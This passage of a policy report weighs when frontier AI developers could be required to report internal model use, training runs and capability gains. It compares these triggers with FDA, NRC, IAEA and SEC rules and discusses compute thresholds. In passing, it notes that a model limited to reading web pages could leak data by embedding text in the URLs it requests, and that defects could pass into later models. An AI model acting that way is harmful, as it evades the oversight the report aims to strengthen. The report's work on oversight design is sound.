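| 4 May | The company finishes training the model | None |

The possible dates span 36 days, and all come before the model is finished. A law that referred to the first use of "the model" would let the developer decide whether the 9 March checkpoint was the same model as the 14 April one.

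#### First use by staff

Developers can sometimes date this event, as Anthropic did when it gave an exact day for its first internal use of an early Mythos Preview. The law would need to exclude testing, or the duty would begin almost as soon as training did. A workable definition might be the first day the company lets anyone use any checkpoint for work other than building or testing that model. The company's access records should show when it gave that permission.

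A second problem is that a model may change every week as new checkpoints arrive, while a drug keeps the same molecular structure throughout a trial. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. A separate 30-day wait for each would use up much of the time before the next one arrived. It would make more sense to handle changes as the IND does, with the company submitting one file for a whole training project and amending it when test results rise by a stated amount or when it widens access.

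The *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends that the government review developers instead of individual models, because a system's abilities depend on the underlying model, the software around it and the computing power it uses. That would avoid arguments about which checkpoint is new, but it would only determine which developers are covered, and the law would still have to specify when they must report.

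Staff who use a new model know that it is new, though an employee whose manager expects them to use it has less freedom to refuse than a trial volunteer. People outside the company, such as customers whose data is in the files the model reads and anyone who later runs software it helped to write, have not agreed to anything. The risk to them is small and indirect if staff only chat with the model, but it grows when the model can change files or act without approval.

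#### First use for AI research

Most people who try a new model inside an AI company are building AI, so on a broad reading this event happens within hours of staff first using the model. Scripps News reports that 90% of Anthropic's research and development now involves Claude in some capacity. A narrower rule could apply only once a model conducts research with little guidance, but that also happens gradually. An engineer might approve every step in March, every tenth step in April and only the final result in May.

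A model that improves a training program can endanger people outside the company only later, through the next model, if the first one introduced a defect that its developers missed or if research sped up so much that safety work fell behind. Those people could be almost anyone, and they have no practical way to give or refuse consent. This candidate therefore concerns a very serious danger, but it is the hardest to assign a date to. The law could more easily require developers to measure the use of AI in research at regular intervals.

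#### First connection to outside systems

A company has to open a network route or issue a password before a model can act on outside systems, and either step normally leaves a timestamped record. A developer might widen access in stages, first letting the model download software from an approved list, then read any web page, and later send messages or log in to accounts. But a model that can only read web pages can still send information out by putting text into the addresses it requests. The duty should therefore begin with the first connection of any kind, including during training.

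The people at risk are the owners and users of the systems that the model can reach. They have no relationship with the developer and usually don't know that the model exists. Connecting the model to those systems is their nearest equivalent to a first dose, and the developer can report it beforehand because it is deliberate. A rule requiring that report would miss accidental connections, which need an incident report instead. It would also miss harm from output that people take outside the lab, for example by copying code from an isolated model into a product.

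A legislature could attach different duties to two of these events. The first use by staff for ordinary work could require a short notice with no wait, which would give developers less reason to keep calling their use "testing". A planned outside connection could require a fuller report and a wait of perhaps a week. The FDA's 30-day wait gives reviewers time to read animal studies, but an AI developer might replace the reported checkpoint in that time.

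### California's summaries of internal use

California requires reports on internal use on a schedule. Under SB 53, large developers must submit summaries of internal-use risk every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule in writing. They submit the summaries through a confidential online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

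A fixed schedule avoids most of the dating problem. If the company must describe its risks at the end of the month, nobody has to decide whether internal deployment began on 9 March or 20 March. A fixed schedule also suits gradual changes, such as a team coming to rely on a model, which may never include a single reportable event.

However, if engineers start using a model the day after the company files a summary, the state may not learn about it until the next summary is due nearly three months later, whereas the FDA must be told about a drug at least 30 days before the first human dose. The developer may also choose a longer interval between summaries if it is reasonable. The law mentions "written updates, as appropriate", but does not specify whether a much more capable model calls for one.

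The wording also ties the summary to assessments the company has made. Cal OES's page lists no minimum set of tests comparable to the toxicology section of an IND, and SB 53 doesn't let the office delay internal use while it asks for more information. The state could improve the summaries without adding a new reporting trigger by specifying their contents, such as which models staff use, what those models can access, how many people and agents use them, and what has changed since the last report.

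### How much can change between quarterly reports

Judging by Anthropic's own figures, three months seems a long interval between summaries. The company says that Claude "led" under 1% of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. According to Scripps News, "led" means that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a human mainly reviews and approves the work. At a constant growth rate, the share would have been at most about 5% in May, so a summary from that month would have understated it at least fivefold by the time the next one was due in August.

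The true factor may be larger, since Scripps News describes the February share as "effectively zero". If it was 0.1%, the share grew 16-fold each quarter. When the starting share is this small, a slight error in it changes the ratio a lot. Anthropic also acknowledged in its September post on the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. Growth has to slow, because another fivefold rise from 26% would exceed 100%. At a constant fivefold rate, the share would have risen by about 4 percentage points in the first three months and 21 in the next three.

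Other measures give quite different results. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before the company had coding agents, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased their output fourfold. The Indian Express reports that staff using the most capable internal model later estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

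METR spent 11 weeks examining how much all this was speeding up Anthropic's progress. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi quotes these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A reporting trigger based on compute would therefore have missed the change.

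A law that required a report once AI had raised research productivity by a set amount would have to specify how to measure the gain as well as its size. Suppose the threshold were a fourfold gain. Staff estimates of a twelvefold gain in their own output would have met it in March, but METR's estimate of a twofold gain in overall progress would not have met it in October.

Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold that the developer wrote. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

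The public cannot easily check which of them is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern about publication, and it makes a confidential report to the government more useful, because officials could see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

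### Proposals for reporting internal use and automated research

Several groups want Congress to require such reports. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends legislation on how companies manage the risks of automated research and report incidents.

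Fist, Khan and colleagues at the think tank are less certain than METR that automation is already speeding up progress a great deal. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they say it is unclear how much automated research will accelerate AI or create severe risks. They recommend that the government work out in advance which level of automation is dangerous, and encourage any company that passes it to move resources from the riskiest research to safer work. They also worry that officials could misuse a new regulatory system. A reporting duty fits their position fairly well, because it would produce the evidence needed to set the level while imposing little else.

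In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported that it would give Washington a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton shapes how the government deals with developers.

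In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a reporting system in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The proposal counts internal use as deployment. Every quarter, each developer would file a confidential report on the automation of its research. It would file another within four business days of discovering a material change, a deadline borrowed from securities law.

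The quarterly reports would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research, with staff estimates of time saved only as a supplement. This seems sensible given how much Anthropic's measures differ, but the regulator would still have to define "autonomous". Otherwise, a company might have an engineer click "approve" once an hour and report the work as supervised.

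ARI tries to prevent this by also requiring figures on human review, including the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. Developers would have to show that the volume and speed of the outputs leave people enough time to assess them properly. Suppose 30,000 agents each produce one output a day and a proper review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing everything would take 7,500 hours a day, or about 940 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing 2% would take 19 people. A staff of 50 could review only about 5%, so a company's claim that they reviewed everything would be implausible.

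The plan does not specify how large a change must be to require the four-day report. If a report were due whenever the AI-led share had doubled since the last filing, Anthropic's growth between February and August would have required one roughly every 39 days. That is about two extra reports a quarter, which seems manageable for a company of that size and would have shown officials the rise while it was happening.

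Under ARI's plan, developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone. In an emergency, the government could halt internal use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. By contrast, the FDA can block a first human trial just because the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. ARI's proposed rules for companies' safety frameworks come closer to that power, since they would require work to stop while the adequacy of a safeguard was in dispute.

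## When does building a reactor need permission, and could the start of a training run be treated the same way?

Drug law applies only once a compound exists and someone plans to give it to a person. Nuclear law applies earlier. In the United States, nobody may begin building a reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the agency examines the plans before the site contains anything that could melt or leak. Like a construction project, a large AI training run is expensive, is planned months ahead, and starts on a day the developer can name. A report due when training starts would also come before the capability gain, whereas a report triggered by internal use would usually come after it.

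### Breaking ground in Wyoming

A groundbreaking ceremony can take place before a reactor has its permit. TerraPower's Natrium plant near Kemmerer, Wyoming, received its permit 21 months after the ceremony.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2024 | TerraPower applies for a construction permit |
| 21 May 2024 | The NRC dockets the application, which means it accepts it for review |
| 10 June 2024 | TerraPower breaks ground |
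| 7 May 2025 | The NRC exempts some parts of the plant from the permit requirement |
| 9 March 2026 | The NRC issues the permit |
| 23 April 2026 | TerraPower officially starts construction |

TerraPower (2024) celebrated "the start of construction" in a press release on the day of the ceremony. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower breaks ground for Natrium plant* (2024) described it more exactly as the start of non-nuclear work, and TerraPower later said that it had begun with non-nuclear support facilities. Only the second start, which Power Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026) dates to 23 April, needed a permit. The NRC (2026) announced on 4 March that its commissioners had authorised the permit, and its staff issued it five days later.

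The government knew about the plant before any of this, because TerraPower had applied for permission 74 days before the ceremony. A builder that needs permission has to apply early enough to allow for the review, which took about 23 months at Kemmerer, so the government learns of the project early even without a reporting deadline. A rule that requires only notice gives builders no such reason to report early, so it needs a deadline.

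### What counts as construction

Whether work counts as construction depends on the activity and the part of the plant it is for. Section 50.10 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR) lists activities such as driving piles, placing concrete in an excavation, installing foundations, and assembling or testing equipment in its final position. These need permission if they are for parts that keep the reactor safe, parts that operators would rely on in an accident, or parts whose failure could disable a safety system or cause an emergency shutdown. They also need permission if they are for parts required for security, fire protection or on-site emergency response.

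A company can therefore clear the land, build roads and dig the hole for the reactor building without a permit, but it cannot pour the reactor's foundation. It can also have components made in a factory, because making a component away from its final location does not count as construction.

A builder that wants to start the foundations early can apply for a limited work authorization. The authorization covers piles, backfill, retaining walls and foundations, but not the equipment that goes on top. The builder must submit a safety analysis of those parts, an environmental report and a plan for restoring the site if the project fails. The NRC must complete an environmental impact statement before granting the authorization.

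It is harder for a regulator to refuse a project after the builder has spent heavily on it. Section 50.10 is meant to keep early work from creating this pressure. The builder does the early work entirely at its own risk, and the NRC must not consider the money already spent when it decides on the full permit. If the NRC refuses the permit, the builder has 18 months to finish restoring the site. An AI agency would face similar pressure if it first learned of a training run after the developer had spent most of the budget.

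### Why the 2007 rule follows safety

The Atomic Energy Act requires a permit for construction but does not define "construction", so regulators had to decide when it begins. In 1960, they defined it as pouring the foundation or installing any permanent part of the facility on the site, but excluded non-nuclear buildings such as turbine halls. In 1972, after Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, they extended the permit requirement to clearing the land. Two years later, they introduced limited work authorizations, which let builders begin some of this work before receiving the full permit.

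The NRC (2007) stopped requiring permission to clear land. Courts had by then made clear that the environmental law governs how agencies use their existing powers and gives them no new ones. Clearing a field creates no radiation hazard, so the NRC concluded that it had no authority to require permission for it. The new definition of construction covers work with a "reasonable nexus" to radiological health and safety or to national defence. The industry had asked for a change, arguing that the old process could add 18 months to construction.

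The first draft of the 2007 rule would have counted excavation as construction. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, objected that the NRC's examples concerned what a hole might reveal about the ground, and that digging it was not itself a safety problem. The final rule does not count excavation as construction. Public Citizen and another campaign group opposed allowing any work before the full permit was issued, saying that early work would confirm to the public that licensing was a sham. The NRC replied that it had authorised early work for more than 30 years.

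The draft had also covered every part that a builder must describe in its safety analysis report, but Areva, a reactor supplier, pointed out that it was not always clear which parts those were. The NRC instead took most of its list from an existing rule on monitoring maintenance. The industry already understood that rule's definition and agreed on how to apply it, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026. AI law has few terms that developers all apply in the same way. Training compute is probably the closest, which helps explain why legislators keep using it.

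### The 2026 proposal

The 2007 definition fits some newer reactors badly. In the Natrium design, tanks of molten salt store heat between the reactor and the turbines. A fault on the turbine side could still cause a scram, so TerraPower needed permission to build some of the equipment there. But NRC staff concluded that such a fault would not significantly affect the reactor's safety. NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Exemption* (2025) allowed TerraPower to build those parts before it had a permit, if it had classified them as having no safety role. If staff later found that TerraPower had misclassified a part, they would refer the case for enforcement.

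The NRC now proposes a similar approach for everyone. Building a part would count as construction only if the way workers build it could affect its ability to perform a safety function. Builders would analyse and classify the parts themselves, and on-site emergency centres would no longer count. The agency could still regulate the excluded parts once the plant was operating.

The proposal would also let some builders start work as soon as the NRC dockets their application. The NRC must already have approved the design for reuse, a reactor of that design must already be operating, and the new site must fall within the design's approved limits. Builders would still need a permit or other specific authorization to start on the reactor vessel, the coolant system, or the systems that control the reaction and remove heat. Kemmerer could not have qualified because it is the first Natrium plant,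 but later Natrium plants might.

The proposal is not yet final. The NRC published it on 16 July 2026, and comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final rule. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as aiming for the commissioners to review it around the end of 2026 or early 2027. Until a final rule takes effect, the 2007 definition applies, with some later amendments.

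An AI law could also require less when a developer repeats something it has already reported, such as retraining a model by the same method on newer data. This would reduce the number of reports but not help much with frontier training, where the developer usually wants a more capable model than its last.

### Reporting the decision to build

The IAEA cannot license a reactor or an enrichment plant, and it relies on states to tell it about new facilities. Under its original rule, from 1976, a state normally had to provide design information at least 180 days before a facility first received nuclear material. A state could therefore spend years building an enrichment plant and tell inspectors only six months before it was ready to use.

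In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA's Board of Governors required states to report new facilities earlier. Under the new rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must provide preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first.

Iran accepted modified Code 3.1 in 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had not ratified the change. The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend the arrangement on its own. In 2009, the agency's legal adviser said that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the arrangement, but he found it difficult to call this a breach of the underlying safeguards agreement because the IAEA had accepted the older rule for so long.

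In September 2009 Iran disclosed it was building an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. It said it had made the decision to build in the second half of 2007, after returning to the 180-day rule. The IAEA had information alleging that design work began in 2006. If Iran had already decided to build the plant then, it should have reported it even under its own reading of the rules. Iran applied modified Code 3.1 again from January 2016 under the international nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021.

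Fordow shows that a decision is difficult to use as a trigger, since the party that owes the report also holds most of the evidence of when it decided. A company's decision to train a model could be just as hard to date, because researchers may discuss a run for months before anyone formally approves it. An AI law could instead use a recorded step, such as the company reserving chips for the run.

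### A notice before a training run

Under a rule of this kind, a developer would notify an agency when it reserves computing power for a run it expects to take a model above a compute threshold, or 30 days before the run starts, whichever is earlier. It would then confirm the start date. The notice would state the expected amount of compute, where the chips are, how long the run should take, how the developer will protect the weights and when it plans to test the model. The notice could also include a forecast of the model's abilities, but the duty to report would not depend on that forecast.

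The developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's weights) per token (a word or part of a word in the training data). A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10^26.

The hardware gives a second estimate. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and expects to use 40% of that capacity. Together, the chips would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and take about 35 days to reach 1.2 × 10^26 operations. If the developer reserved them for 70 days, an official could ask why the two estimates differed by a factor of two.

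The law would also need a list, like the NRC's, of what counts as starting a training run. Buying chips, building a data centre and collecting text could all count as preparation, and the run would start with the first update to the weights in the main run. Small experiments are harder to classify because, unlike clearing a field for a reactor, a small experiment on an already capable model might itself be dangerous by producing a harmful ability. The law should therefore exempt small experiments on new models, but not every run below a certain size.

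The risks also arise at different times. A reactor has no fuel while workers pour its foundations, and under the traditional two-step process the company needs a second licence to operate it. The construction permit mainly prevents mistakes that would be hard to fix later. A model gains its abilities during training, and the developer can save and use a version before the run ends. An early report is therefore more valuable for AI than the comparison with reactors suggests.

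This does not mean developers should have to wait for permission. The NRC reviews a design against detailed engineering requirements, but there is no agreed standard for deciding from a training plan whether a model will be safe. A review as long as Kemmerer's would also outlast several generations of models. With a notice, officials would at least know when to expect a new model and have time to arrange tests or ask about security.

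### Executive Order 14110

The United States briefly had a reporting duty of this kind. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government require information from industry, to make companies report on powerful models they were developing or intended to develop. Until the Commerce Department set other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

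Companies had to report planned and current training, the security measures protecting it, who owned and held the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order used the same number that California later used, but used it to require reports on training as well as to decide which companies the law covered.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. It defined such a cluster as a set of machines in one data centre, linked by very fast networking, with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that capacity, a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The rule therefore identified sites that could carry out a reportable run in about a month, even if the company had not yet announced one.

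A developer could have stayed below the hardware threshold by dividing its chips between two data centres and training one model across both. The rule on models would still have covered that run, because it counted total operations wherever they took place. With both rules, officials could also compare what a company said about its training with what its equipment could do.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that companies file the reports quarterly and include activities planned for the next six months. It never finalised the proposal. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Few models probably passed 10^26 operations in that time, and companies reported in confidence, so there is little public evidence of how useful the reports were.

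### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of a model above its threshold of 10^25 operations. Article 52 gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets Article 51's condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger can require a report before training is complete.

According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this early because they have to allocate computing power in advance. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the total computation before starting its main training run. If a company works out on 10 January that a run planned for March will use 3 × 10^25 operations, it should notify the Commission by 24 January.

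The guidelines let companies estimate compute from the hardware or the model's design, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that expects to use 8 × 10^24 operations may therefore end up slightly above the threshold. It would then have two weeks from learning this to send the notice.

In the EU, a model trained with more compute than the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if it knows enough about the model to act. It can change the threshold as technology develops. A company that never intends to put its model on the European market could dispute whether it has to give notice at all.

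### How quickly a threshold loses its meaning

Compute is a practical trigger because the developer can estimate it in advance and date the start of the run, and an outsider can partly check the figure against the number of chips and the electricity they use. However, compute is only loosely correlated with danger.

The same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as developers find better methods. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, efficiency improves a little under threefold a year, though their range was roughly 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The estimate largely leaves out improvements in post-training, so a sixfold yearly rate is also worth considering.

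| Time after a model that took 10^26 operations | Compute to match it at threefold a year | Compute to match it at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At the threefold rate, a developer could match the original model below the EU's threshold after about 25 months, and at the sixfold rate after 15 months. To keep the American threshold covering models of the same ability, a legislature would have to lower it every two years by a factor of nine at the slower rate or 36 at the faster one.

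Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many of the gains depend on scale and that progress has been much slower for small models. If so, the threshold may remain meaningful longer for developers with modest budgets than the table suggests.

Reinforcement learning creates a different problem, because it can make a model much better at some tasks without another large training run. By the rule of thumb above, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, released in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests at the time. The additional training took little computation by comparison, so R1, one of the strongest models of its time, was probably below both the American and the European thresholds.

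The law should at least count all the training a model has received, as California's does. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning every month. No single run reaches the 10^26 threshold, but the total passes it in the fifth month. Even a cumulative rule would apply too late if a dangerous ability appeared in the first month. The law could also require notice of any large round of reinforcement learning on a model already near the threshold.

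Compute is harder to count when a model is distilled, or trained on a larger model's output. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train several smaller models, and reported that one with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. The EU's guidelines count the compute that a developer uses to generate such training data. But if each example were 5,000 tokens long, generating them all would take only about 3 × 10^20 operations, which is negligible beside a threshold of 10^25. The smaller model benefits from the larger one's training without repeating it. A rule could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, but this might cover thousands of harmless models that learned from a chatbot's output.

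Users can also get more from a model by using more compute when they run it, such as by letting it reason for longer or try a task many times. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces, so a thousand attempts of a million tokens each would take 2 × 10^20 operations. Those extra attempts could allow a cyberattack to succeed where it would otherwise fail, but they would add nothing to the training total. A developer could also report the compute it uses to run its models, although that figure would mostly measure how many people use them.

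A newer, more capable frontier model may take less compute to train than an older one. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that this was probably true of GPT-5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model. A rule that required notice only when a developer exceeded its own largest run would have missed GPT-5. Epoch expected the decline to be temporary because developers would want to combine the new methods with larger runs.

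### Compute as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She thinks current thresholds are likely to fail to reduce risk, and recommends using thresholds that change over time alongside other measures of risk. Her objection would be serious if compute alone decided which safeguards a developer had to use, because a small model that could help someone make a weapon would escape the safeguards, while a large but harmless model would need them.

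In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use of compute. They agree that it is a crude proxy for risk and should not determine which safeguards are necessary. They would use it as an initial filter for models that deserve closer examination, because it is easy to measure before deployment and generally rises with capability. Officials could then evaluate those models to decide which are dangerous, and a mistaken notice would do little harm.

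Defenders also have an answer to improving efficiency. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that better methods help the largest developers too, so the companies with the most compute will usually discover a new capability first and smaller developers will reproduce it later. If this holds, a threshold can warn the government about a new capability even though it misses many later models with it.

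That reply works better for early warning than for tracking who has a dangerous capability. It also assumes that the developers with the most compute use the best methods. R1 fits the argument because it did not lead the field, but GPT-5 shows that the first model with a new ability need not be the one trained with the most compute. A compute filter would be more reliable if officials could also require reports on smaller models that performed unusually well in evaluations.

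The other risk is that the filter gradually covers too many models as computing becomes cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10^26. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, they expected it to capture a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. An agency could examine that many notices fairly closely.

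A relative threshold of this kind would rise over time, whereas the efficiency calculation suggests that it should fall. The threshold needs to rise with the frontier if the government wants to know about each new frontier model, but it needs to fall if the aim is to learn of every model able to do a particular dangerous thing.

A rising threshold would also be harder for developers to apply, since they don't know how much compute their competitors use. The agency would learn this from the notices, but announcing a new threshold after every record run would reveal the size of that run. The agency could instead publish a rounded threshold once a year, which would give developers a fixed number to plan around and disclose less about any one company.

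## When must a company report an event because it matters, and could a capability gain be such an event?

A developer can predict whether a training run will pass a compute threshold, but the threshold misses gains that come from better methods. By contrast, American securities law requires a listed company to report a cyber incident if it would matter to investors. This rule covers kinds of attack that no regulator has thought to list, but the company has to judge for itself whether an incident qualifies.

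### Form 8-K and its cyber item

Listed companies publish regular financial reports. When certain events happen in between, they usually have four business days to disclose them on Form 8-K. The form has about thirty numbered items, and most cover events that a company can easily date, such as changing its auditor, losing a director or completing a large acquisition. Item 8.01 lets companies voluntarily disclose other events.

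Item 1.05, which took effect in December 2023, covers material cybersecurity incidents. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through information systems that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information on them. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the business.

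The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after it discovered the intrusion. The SEC first proposed that companies make this decision "as soon as reasonably practicable after discovery", according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Proposed Rules On Public Company Cybersecurity Disclosures*. Some commenters objected that this would push companies to decide before they knew enough. The final rule requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay", according to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023).

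Commenters also suggested a numerical trigger, such as a loss above a set percentage of revenue. In the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), the SEC kept the general test. It told companies to consider the financial cost, any damage to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations. It refused to let them wait until they had contained the attack. The main exception applies when the Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can normally last up to 60 days, and in extraordinary circumstances the Attorney General can add up to 60 more for national security alone.

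### The tests for materiality

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company had left out of a document asking shareholders to approve its sale. A fact is material if it is substantially likely to seem important to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact would have to significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought that standard too low, because companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivia.

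That works well for things that have already happened, but *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) concerned a merger that might not happen. Basic, a manufacturer, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks when it was, and shareholders who sold before the merger sued. The Court extended the *TSC* test to securities fraud and said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude.

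Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and a buyer may offer 40% more, a $4 billion gain for shareholders. If the deal has a 10% chance, the expected gain is $400 million, or 4% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know. At a 0.5% chance, the expected gain is $20 million, or 0.2%, which probably wouldn't change anyone's decision. The Court set no cut-off, and in practice judges look at the facts behind the probability, such as whether the board has discussed the deal or hired bankers.

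### Material facts that a company may keep secret

A public company must disclose material information only when something specific creates a duty to do so, such as an item on a form, an earlier statement that would otherwise mislead, or the company's own trading in its shares. In *Basic* the Court said that silence is not misleading without a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), it confirmed that investors cannot use the SEC's main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can sue over a half-truth.

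The closest precedent for a capability gain is probably a mining case. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled an extraordinarily rich test hole near Timmins, Ontario, and kept the result quiet for about five months while it bought the surrounding land. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a legitimate business reason for secrecy, but held that insiders who had bought shares in the meantime had broken the law. *Basic* took its probability and magnitude test from that decision.

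A laboratory that finds its new model can do valuable research is in much the same position as the company with the drill hole. The discovery could be highly material, and good news for shareholders, but Form 8-K has no item for it. The laboratory can stay silent for months if it tells no half-truths and neither it nor its insiders trade on the knowledge.

The rule against half-truths constrains listed companies because they have to describe their main risks. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that it had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already taken gigabytes of its data. A listed AI developer could face a similar charge if it told investors that its models "could" break into other companies' systems after one had already done so.

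### How companies have used the cyber item

Few companies have filed under Item 1.05. In 29 months, 29 issuers had done so, while 50 had used the voluntary Item 8.01 for incidents they considered immaterial or had not yet assessed, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary of a tracker that the law firm Debevoise updated on 21 May 2026. Only five issuers filed under both, according to Vaquill's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)*.

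The split partly reflects a request from the SEC's staff. At first, some companies filed under Item 1.05 as a precaution. In May 2024 a senior SEC official discouraged this because the item is for incidents that a company has found material. The staff wanted companies to report other incidents under a separate item so that investors could tell which were serious. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) describes a clear shift to Item 8.01 afterwards. So companies facing a vague test often disclosed more than they had to.

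First filings are often incomplete. Ervine (2025) reports that half of the companies in one review later amended theirs, for example to describe the incident's impact or what else the attacker had done. Under the rule, a company files what it knows and adds the rest when it has it.

The filings also show how long a company may take to disclose an incident. The chipmaker Analog Devices identified unauthorised access to its systems on 23 June 2026 and disclosed it under Item 8.01 on 29 July, 36 days later. It said that someone had taken files but that it did not believe the incident was reasonably likely to be material. Nothing here suggests that the company broke the rule, because the four-day deadline starts only when a company decides that an incident is material, and Analog Devices never did.

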